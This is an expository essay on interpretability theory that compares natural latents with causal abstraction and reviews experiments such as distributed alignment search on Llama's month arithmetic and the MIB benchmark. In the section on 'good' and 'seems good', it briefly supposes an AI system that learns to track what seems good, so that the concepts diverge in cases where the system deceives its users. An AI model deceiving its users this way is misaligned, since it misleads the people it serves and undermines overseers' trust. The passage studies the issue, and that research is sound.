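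Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, a vision model may match the photograph to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car. Longer captions could supply the missing visual details, so they tried descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all pairs of images by similarity, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between two vision models. Most of the agreement came from the three largest directions of variation. The correlation was 0.75 with only those directions included and fell to 0.55 when the rest were added.

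The tendency for more capable language models to match vision models more closely has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among the newer ones, higher scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer came with a closer match. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks of language prediction and common sense.

How much convergence we find depends on what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify this. For example, if two networks each represent every one of 1,000 inputs with 4,000 numbers, some linear map will usually convert one network's representations exactly into the other's, even if the two are unrelated. If we require the distances between inputs' representations to be equal in both networks,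 networks of different designs will almost never match.

Natural latents give a specific requirement for a shared concept. If an image and its caption are the observables, a natural latent between them would contain the information that can be recovered from either one alone. A short caption usually mentions a car but not its pose, so we should expect agreement about broad categories and little else, which fits the results for short captions. The results for longer captions are harder to interpret, because a difference in how two models arrange their information doesn't show that either one lacks it. None of the four studies that compared models' representations tested mediation or redundancy, the two conditions that define a natural latent.

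Networks trained in nearly the same way can also learn different things. *Natural Abstractions* lists several examples from before 2024. An early study of image networks found some features that recurred across training runs and others that appeared in only one. Different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. Networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups differed in which representations they learned and in what order, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order. The evidence from biology is mixed too. Flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, but these neurons form pinwheel patterns in the visual cortex of only some animals.

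These cases count against the idea that every useful feature is universal. They are weaker evidence against natural latents, since two networks can contain the same information about the world and represent it differently. But if almost any difference between networks can count as a difference in representation, then finding similar representations doesn't support the theory much either.

### Too many natural latents

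Suppose the features that all dogs share form a natural latent across dogs. Grey dogs have more in common than dogs in general, and grey dogs with three legs have even more. Thirty yes-or-no traits give over a billion combinations that could define such a group. Charlie Steiner has argued that there are too many natural abstractions for the idea to be very useful, since no learner could learn them all and two learners might choose different ones.

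*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees, and that a concept is natural to the extent that most algorithms that can learn about our universe efficiently have a built-in tendency to favour it. This may well be true, but as an explanation of shared concepts it is circular unless someone can say which concepts those algorithms favour without first looking at what they learn.

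A better reply is that some latents are relevant to much more of the world than others. The common features of cats show up wherever there are cats, while one cat's genome shows up only in that cat's cells. An agent that knows nothing about its future surroundings is more likely to need the common features, though an agent that lives with the cat has a reason to learn more about it. Ranking latents by how widespread they are gives a rough order that doesn't depend on any particular learner. That order doesn't always match how much a feature matters to a learner; a mouse, for example, needs to recognise a cat the first time it meets one.

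*Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory, which has similar aims to Wentworth and Lorell's but handles many latents at once. Each latent belongs to a particular set of observables. For example, suppose there are four animals, with one random bit describing all of them, another describing only the first two, and another describing only the last two. Each animal's data consist of the two bits that apply to it. No single variable is a natural latent across all four, because the first two animals share a bit that the others don't reveal. The natural latent between the first and third animals is the bit common to all four, while the one between the first and second also includes their group's bit.

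Condensation puts each of the three bits in its own latent. To score a model on any group of observables, we add up the entropy of the latents that contribute to the group and compare the total with the entropy of the group. For the first animal alone, both are 2 bits, which is a perfect score. A model that put all three bits into one latent would use 3 bits to describe an animal with only 2. If two models have perfect scores for every group, then each latent, taken together with the more general ones above it, is a function of the corresponding latents in the other model. This organizes the overlapping natural latents, but the agents still have to agree on the observables, and an agent with limited memory still has to choose which latents to learn.

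### "Good" and "seems good"

Abundance is a more serious problem when two similar concepts have very different consequences. If "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good" probably is too, and an AI system might learn either or both. Suppose each applies to half of all cases and they disagree in 1% of cases, which could include every case in which the system deceives its users. Knowing whether an action seems good then leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it is good. An approximate natural latent can easily have a larger error than this, so the conditions wouldn't reliably tell the two concepts apart.

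An interchange intervention can distinguish "good" from "seems good" if the researcher has examples where the two differ. For example, the source could be an action that looks good but is harmful, and the base one that looks bad but is harmless. Copying a variable that stores "seems good" from the source to the base would make the system treat the base action more favourably, while copying one that stores "good" would make it treat the action less favourably. Such examples are hard to find because the researcher has to know that an action is harmful even though it looks fine. A laboratory test can settle whether something is a diamond, but there is no comparable test for human values.

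### Concepts that depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when different systems share abstractions, it is mainly because the systems are alike. Someone with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, and a program with unlimited memory may not need concepts at all. The essay's main example is a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels that starts in a random pattern. System A gets points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. System B gets points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central square. If both have to use short programs, A will probably learn to distinguish the top half from the bottom, and B the rim from the centre.

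Natural latents give no reason to prefer either division, because the pixels in the starting pattern are independent. They share no information, so their natural latent is a constant. But suppose an observer sees a finished board without knowing which system played. The two systems colour 18 of the 36 pixels differently, and any one of those 18 reveals which one played. The player's identity also fixes the colours of all 18, so it is an exact natural latent across them. An observer with no interest in either score would have a reason to learn which system played, and might never think of the board in terms of A's goal.

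A defender of natural abstractions replies in the comments that capable systems should converge even when their goals and constraints differ, provided that the environment rewards fairly general abilities and the systems acquire them. The defender adds that a failure to converge would count strongly against the hypothesis. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts for both as their technology improved. Another commenter suggests putting A and B on the same board. Each would then need to predict the other's moves, and A would have a reason to learn about the rim and the centre.

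These replies make the hypothesis testable but narrower. A's new concepts come from B's goals, which are now part of A's environment. The pixel game and Grant's counting networks are too limited to be evidence against this narrower hypothesis, because each system has only one simple task. A fair test would need several systems with broad abilities and different goals in the same environment, and a way to check whether a variable from one system still works when researchers move it into another.

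## Which theory has more experimental support

Experiments can test whether real systems come close to meeting the conditions of each theory's theorems, and whether methods built on the theories find something true about those systems. The theorems themselves don't depend on experiments. For natural latents, good evidence would be a variable in a trained network with small mediation and redundancy errors. For causal abstraction, it would be a simple algorithm that predicts the results of interchange interventions much better than a baseline does, using an alignment map restricted enough to fail when the algorithm is wrong. A single successful experiment on one task does little to support the more ambitious claim that the concepts a theory identifies are the right ones, meaning the ones a system relies on across many situations or the ones other minds would share.

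### Early applications to language models

Geiger, Lu and colleagues' 2021 paper tested BERT, an early language model, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some". The proposed algorithm computed the logical relation between matching phrases and combined the results step by step. BERT's hidden states matched parts of this algorithm, but a simpler network's did not.

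In 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters. They asked it whether an amount of money lay between two limits. Algorithms that compare the amount with a limit and store a yes-or-no answer fitted Alpaca well, while two alternatives fitted it less well. These studies showed that the method could work on language models and distinguish some hypotheses. However, both used artificial tasks and candidate algorithms that the researchers had specified in advance.

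### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* is a more demanding test. It studies how Llama 3.1 adds numbers up to 100 and answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, like the numbers on a clock face, so Llama might find the answer by moving around the circle. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

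Llama's mistakes are already evidence against the idea that it answers month questions by moving around a circle. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the count went past December. Moving around a circle should be equally easy in both cases.

The researchers then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for three variables in the hidden state at the end of the question: the starting point (August), the number to add (six) and the answer. For each task, they trained on 3,584 pairs of questions that Llama answers correctly and tested on 512 others. The best results came from layer 18 of 32, with the first two variables just before the layer's main block of neurons and the answer just after it:

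| Task | Starting point | Number to add | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For months, a swap that did nothing would match the prediction only about one time in twelve, so most of these scores are very high. For weekdays, swapping the whole hidden state at the same position transferred the number to add 81% of the time at layer 15, but it could not isolate the starting day at any layer. The low scores for the two inputs in ordinary addition may mean that Llama has already started to combine them.

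These scores don't distinguish the circle hypothesis from the sum hypothesis, because both include a starting point, a number to add and an answer. The decisive experiment copied the part of the hidden state that represents the answer from one task into another. If Llama computes 14 as an intermediate step to February, then copying this part from "6+8=" into a month question should make it output "February". On month questions, this worked about as often as Llama answers correctly without the intervention. It worked at least 40% of the time on each of the three cyclic tasks.

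The researchers also swapped states in the other direction, and when they copied the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem, Llama usually answered 14. Across all the month questions, the swap produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and it never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15, which both mean March, led to different numbers. Even for questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

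This is better evidence than a high score on one task. The search on month questions used only months as targets, so it did not train the map to produce sums. A false match between unrelated directions would be unlikely to predict these results.

The study also found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 block, that do most of the adding. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups that track the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. If Llama were working directly with months or weekdays, we would expect remainders after division by 12 or 7 instead.

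The results for weekdays are less convincing. People don't agree on which day is number one, and Llama doesn't seem to have a consistent numbering either. The swaps made sense if Monday was 5, but when the researchers changed the sum by adjusting the remainders directly, the results fit best if Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. They acknowledge that this is messy. Choosing the numbering after seeing the outputs also makes it easier for the hypothesis to fit. The study covers one model and questions that count forward, and it doesn't explain how Llama turns 14 into February.

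### A benchmark for causal variables

Researchers who choose their own task, model and baseline can easily make a method look good. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which fixes these choices and keeps some test data private. One of its two tracks tests how well each method locates a given variable from a high-level algorithm in a language model.

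In one task, the model reads that a box is brown and must choose its colour from four lettered options. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves the letter at that position. The benchmark separates these two variables by using pairs of questions in which both the position and the letters differ. Suppose the base question has options A to D with the right answer last, and the source question has options P to S with the right answer second. Copying the position from the source should make the model answer B, while copying the letter should make it answer Q.

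Other tasks are to name a city's country, continent or language, or to add two numbers of up to two digits. For addition, the variable is the carried digit, which Sutter and colleagues later studied using more flexible maps.

The benchmark compares DAS with methods that can't build new directions. These methods start with the network's own neurons, or with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and learn which ones to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole hidden state. The scores for Llama 3.1 are averages across layers, with the best layer in brackets:

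| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 77% (91%) | 66% (73%) | 58% (65%) | 46% (68%) |
| Letter of the right option | 94% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 80% (99%) | 77% (100%) |
| City's continent | 75% (83%) | 68% (80%) | 64% (72%) | 53% (62%) |
| City's country | 58% (64%) | 53% (59%) | 50% (57%) | 47% (53%) |
| Carried one | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 38% (55%) | 35% (45%) |

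The position result is good evidence that Llama uses position to choose a letter. But the algorithm looks up the position in a table, so a high score doesn't explain how Llama identifies the right option.

The scores for cities are less impressive than they look, because in half of the tests the question is about a different attribute from the one the researchers swap, so the answer should stay the same. A swap that never changed the answer would therefore score about 50%, which makes 64% for a city's country only a modest success.

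DAS did best overall. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because DAS is the only method that builds its directions from the proposed algorithm. Autoencoder features generally did no better than neurons. This counts against autoencoders if the network uses the researchers' variables, but if it uses different ones, a method that finds them could also score badly.

The clearest failure was the search for a variable that stores the carried one. Scores for Gemma 2, a smaller model, were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that the models may have no such variable or may store it nonlinearly. The neurons described in *Arithmetic in the Wild* offer a possible reason why the models might not have one, since a system that tracks the remainder of the whole sum after division by 100 can add two-digit numbers without carrying. Either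 way, the failure is mildly reassuring about the method, because a search limited to rotations didn't just confirm the algorithm that children learn at school.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe outside teams' attempts to improve on these scores. Only one team entered this track, with two versions of DAS that apply nonlinear functions during training. In Llama, the simpler version raised the best-layer score for a city's country from 64% to 79% and for its continent from 83% to 89%. For the carried 1, it scored 65%, the same as ordinary DAS. The more complex version did about as well on cities and slightly better on one of the multiple-choice tasks.

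These gains may not mean that we understand the models better, because more flexible methods can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. Arad and colleagues call for more controls to show that the variables are really in the model.

### What has been tried with natural latents

As of 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured both the mediation error and the redundancy error of a variable taken from a trained network. The numerical example in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper is a calculation about coin flips. For evidence about real minds and networks, they cite other people's findings, including the success of "grafting and merging", in which researchers combine parts of separately trained networks. This success suggests that the networks have compatible internal representations, but it doesn't show that natural latents are the reason.

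Wentworth ran some informal experiments before he and Lorell developed natural latents. The first used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A handful of images that the network got wrong, or barely got right, dominated the results, and the effect he was looking for did not matter much.

He then tried image generators, networks that turn a list of numbers into a picture. For a given picture, he calculated how every pixel would respond to a small change in each number. He then used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the main ways the picture could change. He took two generators trained on the same data and found inputs that made both produce roughly the same picture. The ways that picture could change were roughly the same in both networks.

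He also looked at separate chunks of a picture. If natural abstractions exist, distant chunks should depend strongly on the same few combinations of input numbers and otherwise be nearly independent, which is basically what he found.

The agreement between the generators is the weaker result, because two networks that have learned the same collection of pictures should produce similar variations whatever their internal variables. The translation theorem assumes this kind of agreement. The result about distant chunks is closer to mediation and redundancy, though it only concerns small changes to a particular picture. Wentworth described these experiments as rough checks that didn't test careful predictions from the theory, and said they revealed little about what happens inside networks.

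According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, natural latents had basically solved the problem of approximation, so the next step was to close the gap between theory and practice, ultimately by building a product and getting feedback from users. Wentworth later said that newer experiments had worked about as well as his earlier one with image generators, but that the goal was now more demanding. For example, he wanted to move one person's head in a picture, rather than make just any natural change to it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes another way to get feedback, which is to check how well the mathematics applies to ordinary physical systems. This can show whether the definitions suit things like gases, but not whether a learner will acquire the concepts they pick out.

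### What a direct test would involve

Wentworth expects researchers to use the theory mainly to check signals they have found inside a network by any method. They would choose some observables and test whether the signal satisfies mediation and redundancy. When a reader asked whether they would do this by sampling data or by analysing the network's mechanism, Wentworth replied that this was a big open question.

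Redundancy is the easier condition to check with data. Suppose a signal in an image network seems to represent the colour of a bicycle, and the observables are two patches of a photograph. A researcher can train a second network to predict the signal from one patch. Its average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy in bits, is an upper limit on the uncertainty about the signal given that patch. If each patch alone predicts the signal well, the signal is close to redundant.

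Mediation is harder to test because the researcher has to show that the patches have nothing else in common. If a second network finds no remaining connection, it may not be good enough to find one. Patches of a real photograph share lighting, focus and scenery, so the colour of the bicycle would almost certainly fail the test on its own. The researcher would need either a large group of signals, or observables that share very little.

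The sum that Llama computes for month questions is one of the best-supported causal variables in a language model, but it is not a natural latent between the question and the correct answer. Let the question and the correct answer be the two observables, with all 288 combinations of month and number equally likely. The sum mediates exactly between them, because it determines the answer. But the answer does not determine the sum. An answer of February could come from a sum of 2, 14 or 26, and on average the answer leaves 1.36 of the sum's 4.94 bits unknown.

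This isn't evidence against natural latents, since Wentworth and Lorell don't claim that networks store only natural latents. It also isn't really a test of Llama, because the figures follow from the arithmetic of months. A proper test would use signals measured inside a network and data with more natural variation.

### The criticism that experiments were missing

In their 2023 survey of the programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner said it was worrying that nobody had done any major experiments, more than three years after the work began and almost two after Wentworth announced the project. Wentworth regarded the natural abstraction hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim, and the theory was originally developed to test it. Chan, Lang and Jenner accepted that some experiments need theory first. But other researchers were already investigating whether networks learn similar features, and it was unclear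 whether the programme was much closer to a major test than two years earlier.

Wentworth replied that he had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. He said it was hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing because he hadn't worked out some of the details. He liked the experiments the survey proposed, but he ran experiments to find the right answers rather than to convince others.

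This was a reasonable position in 2023. His main results were about infinite limits, and he agreed with the survey that real abstractions are finite and that the theory needed to handle them. It is less convincing now that natural latents have precise conditions with errors measured in bits. Researchers still have to decide which observables to use and how to estimate the errors, but they could do both in advance for one well-understood dataset and publish whatever they find.

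### How far the evidence goes

Causal abstraction has much more experimental support, mainly for the claim that its methods can find real structure in networks. Researchers have applied these methods to several models and many tasks, with both high scores and informative failures.

The evidence that causal abstraction identifies the right concepts is much weaker. In all these studies, researchers supplied the variables and chose a narrow task in which those variables would matter. The benchmark also used only questions that the models answer correctly, so its scores are weak evidence about what happens when they fail. The Llama study also used only correctly answered questions when it searched for its variables, but its swaps between tasks included questions that Llama got wrong. The largest model in any of these studies has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026.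 A high score shows that a researcher can control a model's answers on the chosen task through a variable, but the model may not use that variable elsewhere, and a different variable might have scored as well.

The study of months goes further because it found the same mechanism in four tasks and ruled out a plausible rival explanation. But the idea that Llama adds in base 10 came from earlier research on how language models represent numbers. The definition of causal abstraction helped researchers test that idea, but they couldn't have got the idea from the definition.

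There is hardly any direct evidence for or against natural latents. The theory could still be right, and it makes a bolder claim than causal abstraction does, which is that the structure of the data can show which concepts a learner is likely to form. Researchers could test this by using the theory's two conditions to predict a variable before looking inside a network, then checking whether the network uses it. A successful prediction would be stronger evidence about concepts than a high score for a variable the researchers had chosen themselves.

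## Can the two theories be joined

A joint theory would establish when a variable predicted from natural latents should also pass a causal test. Wentworth took a step towards one in 2020 by listing several conditions for a good abstraction, including a causal condition that extends the one about information.

He starts with many low-level variables X₁, …, Xₙ, such as the exact voltages in separate chunks of a computer chip. Each has a summary Hᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ), such as the binary digits that the voltages encode. For any set R of chunks that are all far apart, the summaries should account for everything the chunks have in common:

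P(X_R, H_R) = P(H_R) × ∏ P(Xᵢ | Hᵢ)

where the product runs over the chunks in R. This is mediation, with all the summaries together as the mediator. If the summaries always equal each other, as the temperatures of different regions do in a gas at equilibrium, each chunk also determines the shared value, and that value is a natural latent. In general the summaries can differ, so the condition doesn't include redundancy.

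For the causal version, let C be a set of chunks that someone changes, far from the chunks in R. Wentworth requires that

P(X_R, H_R | do(X_C = x)) = P(H_R | do(H_C = f(x))) × ∏ P(Xᵢ | Hᵢ)

To predict the effect on R, we then need only the summaries of the changed chunks. If we add up the probabilities of all low-level states of R with the same summaries, the formula reduces to

P(H_R | do(X_C = x)) = P(H_R | do(H_C = f(x)))

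which is the commuting condition of causal abstraction, applied to changes in C and effects in R. Wentworth's formula also constrains the details that the summaries leave out. If heating one end of a container brought the far end to the predicted temperature but left all its molecules in one corner, the commuting condition for temperature would hold and Wentworth's formula would fail. On the other hand, his formula doesn't apply to variables that are close together.

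The three-bit adder satisfies the causal version if we treat (x, y) as one chunk, summarized by S, and the output as another, which is its own summary. But S isn't a natural latent between them, because the output often doesn't determine S. So adding interventions to mediation gives something close to causal abstraction, but it doesn't guarantee redundancy.

Wentworth thought the strict formula was too strong for many real systems. Nobody expects the equations for fluids to hold after someone pushes all the molecules in a small cell into its corner. He therefore suggested a weaker version, in which setting the summary to h means choosing a typical low-level state with that summary:

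do(X_C = a random sample from P(X_C | H_C = h))

The sample could also come from another distribution, for example one that describes the machine carrying out the intervention.

### Swapping and scrubbing

An interchange intervention has this weaker form if the researcher picks the source at random from the inputs with the desired value. For instance, to set S to 1 in the adder, the researcher picks a source in which (x, y) is (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability, and copies the corresponding part of the hidden state. The copied state is a random sample from the states that accompany S = 1.

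The two approaches judge the result differently. Suppose the output is x + 2y + z. Setting S to 1 gives 1 + z half the time and 2 + z the other half. A high-level model that picks between these at random with equal probability predicts the right distribution, so S passes Wentworth's weaker test. Interchange-intervention accuracy compares each output with a single prediction, so an algorithm that stores only S and z can score at most 75%.

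Wentworth's factorisation also helps to explain when swaps produce abnormal hidden states. Suppose the details of each part of a hidden state depend only on that part's own high-level value. Then combining one part from the source with the rest from the base gives what looks like an ordinary hidden state, as long as some input has that combination of high-level values. If the parts share further details, the swap can create combinations that the network never computes. This happened in Grant and colleagues' example, where two numbers shared their exact size but the high-level variable recorded only a sign. A researcher could therefore test for mediation before swapping, to see which swaps are likely to produce abnormal states.

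Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed, is closer to Wentworth's condition about information. A researcher proposes an algorithm and says which part of the network computes each of its variables. The test then replaces each part's value with the value it takes on another input for which the algorithm's variable is the same. Parts that don't correspond to any variable get values from unrelated inputs. If the researcher is right, the network's average behaviour should stay the same.

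For example, if the base is (0, 1, 1), the part for S could come from (1, 0, 0), where S is also 1, but not from (1, 1, 0), where S is 2. The test checks whether the network ignores the details that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. It never changes S from 1 to 2, so it doesn't directly check what S does. A hypothesis that stores the whole input at every step always passes, because it allows no replacements that change anything.

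Comparing averages can also hide errors. If the output is x + 2y + z, scrubbing S changes some outputs from 1 + z to 2 + z and just as many from 2 + z to 1 + z, so the average stays the same and S passes. Researchers usually apply the method to the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. The loss would reveal the problem here because scrubbing makes a quarter of the answers wrong.

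Causal scrubbing is stricter than interchange interventions in one respect. It treats each path from input to output separately, so a unit that feeds two later units can have a different value for each. This can expose failures that interchange interventions miss, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

### Finding the variables without a hypothesis

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both need someone to propose the high-level variables. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn these variables from low-level measurements instead. They assume that the low-level variables affect each other only through a small number of unmeasured factors. A factor's parents are the low-level variables that determine it, and its children are those it influences directly.

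Under this assumption, two narrow tables, Q and R, determine the low-level causal graph. Let A be the table with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if variable i directly affects variable j. Q and R are much narrower than A, with Qᵢₖ = 1 if variable i feeds factor k and Rⱼₖ = 1 if factor k influences variable j. Then Aᵢⱼ = 1 exactly when some factor k has Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1.

Saulus and colleagues prove that the model containing only the factors is a uniform transformation of the low-level model, which is one of the weaker kinds of causal abstraction. The map τ computes each factor from its parents. Setting a low-level variable changes the rule for every factor it feeds. In the adder, do(x = 1) had no translation when the only way to intervene on S was to fix its value. Here it translates to replacing the rule S = x + y with S = 1 + y. The proof works through the graph from causes to effects and shows, for each factor,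 that intervening on the low-level model and then applying τ gives the same result as making the translated intervention on the factor model.

The theorem assumes that the factors are known. To recover them, Saulus and colleagues assume that each factor has anchors: at least one parent that feeds no other factor and at least one child that no other factor influences. They prove that the low-level graph then determines how the factors connect to the variables, up to the order of the factors.

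The adder shows why anchors matter. If we measure only x, y, z and the output, the graph has three arrows into the output, and a single factor, x + y + z, explains them all. S doesn't appear. Now suppose the system also has one display that shows S and another that shows z. The bits x and y affect the first display and the output, while z affects the second display and the output. The simplest explanation now has two factors, one fed by x and y and the other by z, and each has its own display as an anchor. (To learn the graph from data in the first place, the theory also requires each factor to have at least two parents, so z would need a partner.)

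Anchors allow more overlap than constructive abstraction does, since most low-level variables can belong to several factors. Anchors identify the connections but not the factors' values, which someone could relabel without changing anything measurable. If each factor is a linear function of its parents and the variables can take any real value, only the factors' scales and zero points remain undetermined.

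Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors. When the rules into the factors, out of them or both were linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. In one setup with 64 variables and six factors, the correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.69 after a random rotation mixed the true factors. When all the rules were nonlinear, the correlation fell to 0.63, roughly as the theory predicts, because it allows any relabelling of the factors in that case. A measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave 0.79 with 64 variables and 0.70 with 16.

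They also trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6, then looked for three factors in the networks' 96 hidden units. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. On the nonlinear measure, the factors scored 0.72 for concepts relevant to the task and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. The factors matched divisibility by 3 much less closely than they matched evenness.

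This is promising, but the experiment measured only correlations. Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing a factor changes a network's answers as the high-level model predicts. They also had to choose the number of factors in advance.

### Are the factors natural latents?

The factors partly satisfy mediation. A low-level variable depends on earlier variables only through the factors that influence it. If each variable's noise is independent of the others', those factors together mediate between the variable and everything before it. A single factor mediates between its parents and any child that it alone influences. However, conditioning on every factor can break mediation, because a later factor may depend on two variables. Knowing its value then makes the two variables dependent, just as knowing the state of the lamp that shows whether two coins match makes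 the coins dependent.

Redundancy is less certain to hold. A factor's parents determine it jointly, but one parent may reveal little about it. In the adder, knowing x alone reduces the uncertainty about S only from 1.5 bits to 1 bit. An anchor is a child that depends on no other factor, but it might not reveal the factor's value. A display that shows S exactly makes S an exact natural latent between (x, y) and the display. A light that comes on whenever S is above zero is an equally valid anchor, but it leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about S.

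Many noisy anchors can together determine a factor almost exactly, just as many flips reveal a coin's bias. A factor with many informative anchors should therefore be approximately a natural latent between its parents and those anchors. It would be interesting to measure how closely this holds in a trained network, especially since the method has already found the candidate variables.

### Abstractions that preserve answers

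*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* offers a more general framework, using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. It treats a model as a way to answer a chosen set of queries. Each query takes some inputs and returns a value or a probability distribution. An abstraction pairs high-level queries with low-level ones so that

τ_out ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_in

The symbol ∘ means "after". Q_L and Q_H are the low-level and high-level queries, and τ_in and τ_out summarise the low-level inputs and outputs. Asking the low-level query and then summarising the answer must give the same result as summarising the inputs and then asking the high-level query.

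One of its examples, from Beckers and Halpern, concerns 99 people who vote on a petition after a campaign has chosen which advertisements to run. The high-level model divides them into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group and whether more than 49 people voted yes overall. One possible query is whether the petition succeeds if someone sets the first group's votes. This query has to specify all 33 votes in the low-level model but only their total in the high-level model.

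Different sets of queries produce different kinds of causal abstraction. Queries that set variables to chosen values give constructive abstraction, and queries that set them to values they take on other inputs give the weaker relation that interchange interventions test. A third set concerns what would have happened if things had been different. Lorenz and Tull explain in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction (Extended Abstract)* that the field has no agreed formalism and no consensus about which definition suits which situation. In their framework, an abstraction is a "natural transformation", a standard term in category theory that is unrelated to natural latents.

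Natural latents might be what we get from observational queries, such as asking for the distribution of Y given X. If f summarises X and we leave Y as it is, the consistency equation becomes Wentworth's 2020 criterion for a good summary, P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)). We could also ask for the distribution of X given Y, using a summary g(Y). Together, the two criteria require each summary to keep all the information its own variable carries about the other.

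A natural latent also requires the two summaries to agree, up to relabelling, and no choice of queries ensures this. The high-level model must give the right joint distribution for f(X) and g(Y), but it can do so whether the two always agree or are only loosely related. Natural latents are therefore not a special case of the framework, although causal abstraction and the older idea that led to natural latents are. Researchers could still express mediation and redundancy in the mathematical language by adding them as extra equations.

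In the petition example, those equations would distinguish between two variables in the high-level causal model that the consistency equation doesn't tell apart. Suppose the campaign runs one of two advertisements, chosen at random, and each person independently votes yes with probability 0.7 after the first and 0.3 after the second. Any one group's votes then leave only 0.03 bits of uncertainty about which advertisement ran, so the advertisement is a good approximate natural latent across the groups. The number of yes votes in the first group is not one, because the other groups reveal little about it beyond which advertisement ran.

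### A causal bottleneck and a space of factors

A more direct combination of information and intervention is to compress a variable while keeping control over something it affects. The information bottleneck, an older method, compresses X into a summary T that still predicts a target Y. It does this by minimising I(X; T) − β I(T; Y), where β sets how much the predictive information is worth. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace the second term:

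I(X; T) − β I_c(Y | do(T))

I_c measures how much setting T reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. Setting T to a value means choosing X at random from the values that T could stand for, as in Wentworth's weaker condition. The experiments weight every value of X equally, however common it normally is.

One of these experiments resembles the adder. Two bits, X₁ and X₂, affect Y through their sum, but a hidden switch W affects both X₁ and Y. When W is on, X₁ is always 1 if X₂ is 1. Observing X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1 therefore implies that W is off, while X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0 leaves W uncertain. The two cases have the same sum and the same effect on Y, but a summary designed for prediction can benefit from separating them. When Simoes and colleagues set the causal method to maximize control, it recovered the sum in 98% of runs, using only observational data that included W. The ordinary bottleneck failed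 to recover it.

The two bottlenecks agree in the original adder, which has no such switch. Both give S when they keep everything that x and y reveal about the output and as little else as possible. The causal bottleneck can therefore find good causal summaries, but the researcher has to choose the target, and T need not be recoverable from Y.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative to causal graphs that can represent variables at every level of detail together, including variables that determine each other exactly. In the adder, the underlying space is the eight combinations of x, y and z, and S and the output are functions on this space. Two variables are structurally independent if they are independent whatever separate probabilities are assigned to the underlying factors.

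The lamp that comes on when two coins match shows how structural independence differs from ordinary independence. If both coins are fair, seeing the lamp tells us nothing about the first coin. If the second coin is biased, seeing the lamp does tell us something about the first, so the two are not structurally independent. In the adder, S and z are structurally independent because no choice of probabilities for the three bits can make them dependent.

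This idea could help with a joint theory because changing the probability of an independent input is a simple kind of intervention. S mediates between (x, y) and the output whatever the probability of each bit, so these interventions don't affect its mediation. They can change its redundancy error, which depends on how often z is 1. Garrabrant and colleagues, including Sam Eisenstat, who originated condensation, provide a way to distinguish independence that comes from a system's structure from independence that holds only because of its particular probabilities.

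### What a joint theorem would have to prove

Erik Jenner wrote in *Research agenda* that it would be exciting if his approach and Wentworth's converged, and he called this "speculative but not impossible". He expected to need probability in his framework once he dealt with approximate abstractions. He also noted that his commuting condition allows two useless abstractions, one that keeps the entire computation and one that keeps nothing. The redundancy and mediation conditions rule out similar extremes among latents, so they could help select among the many causal abstractions of a system.

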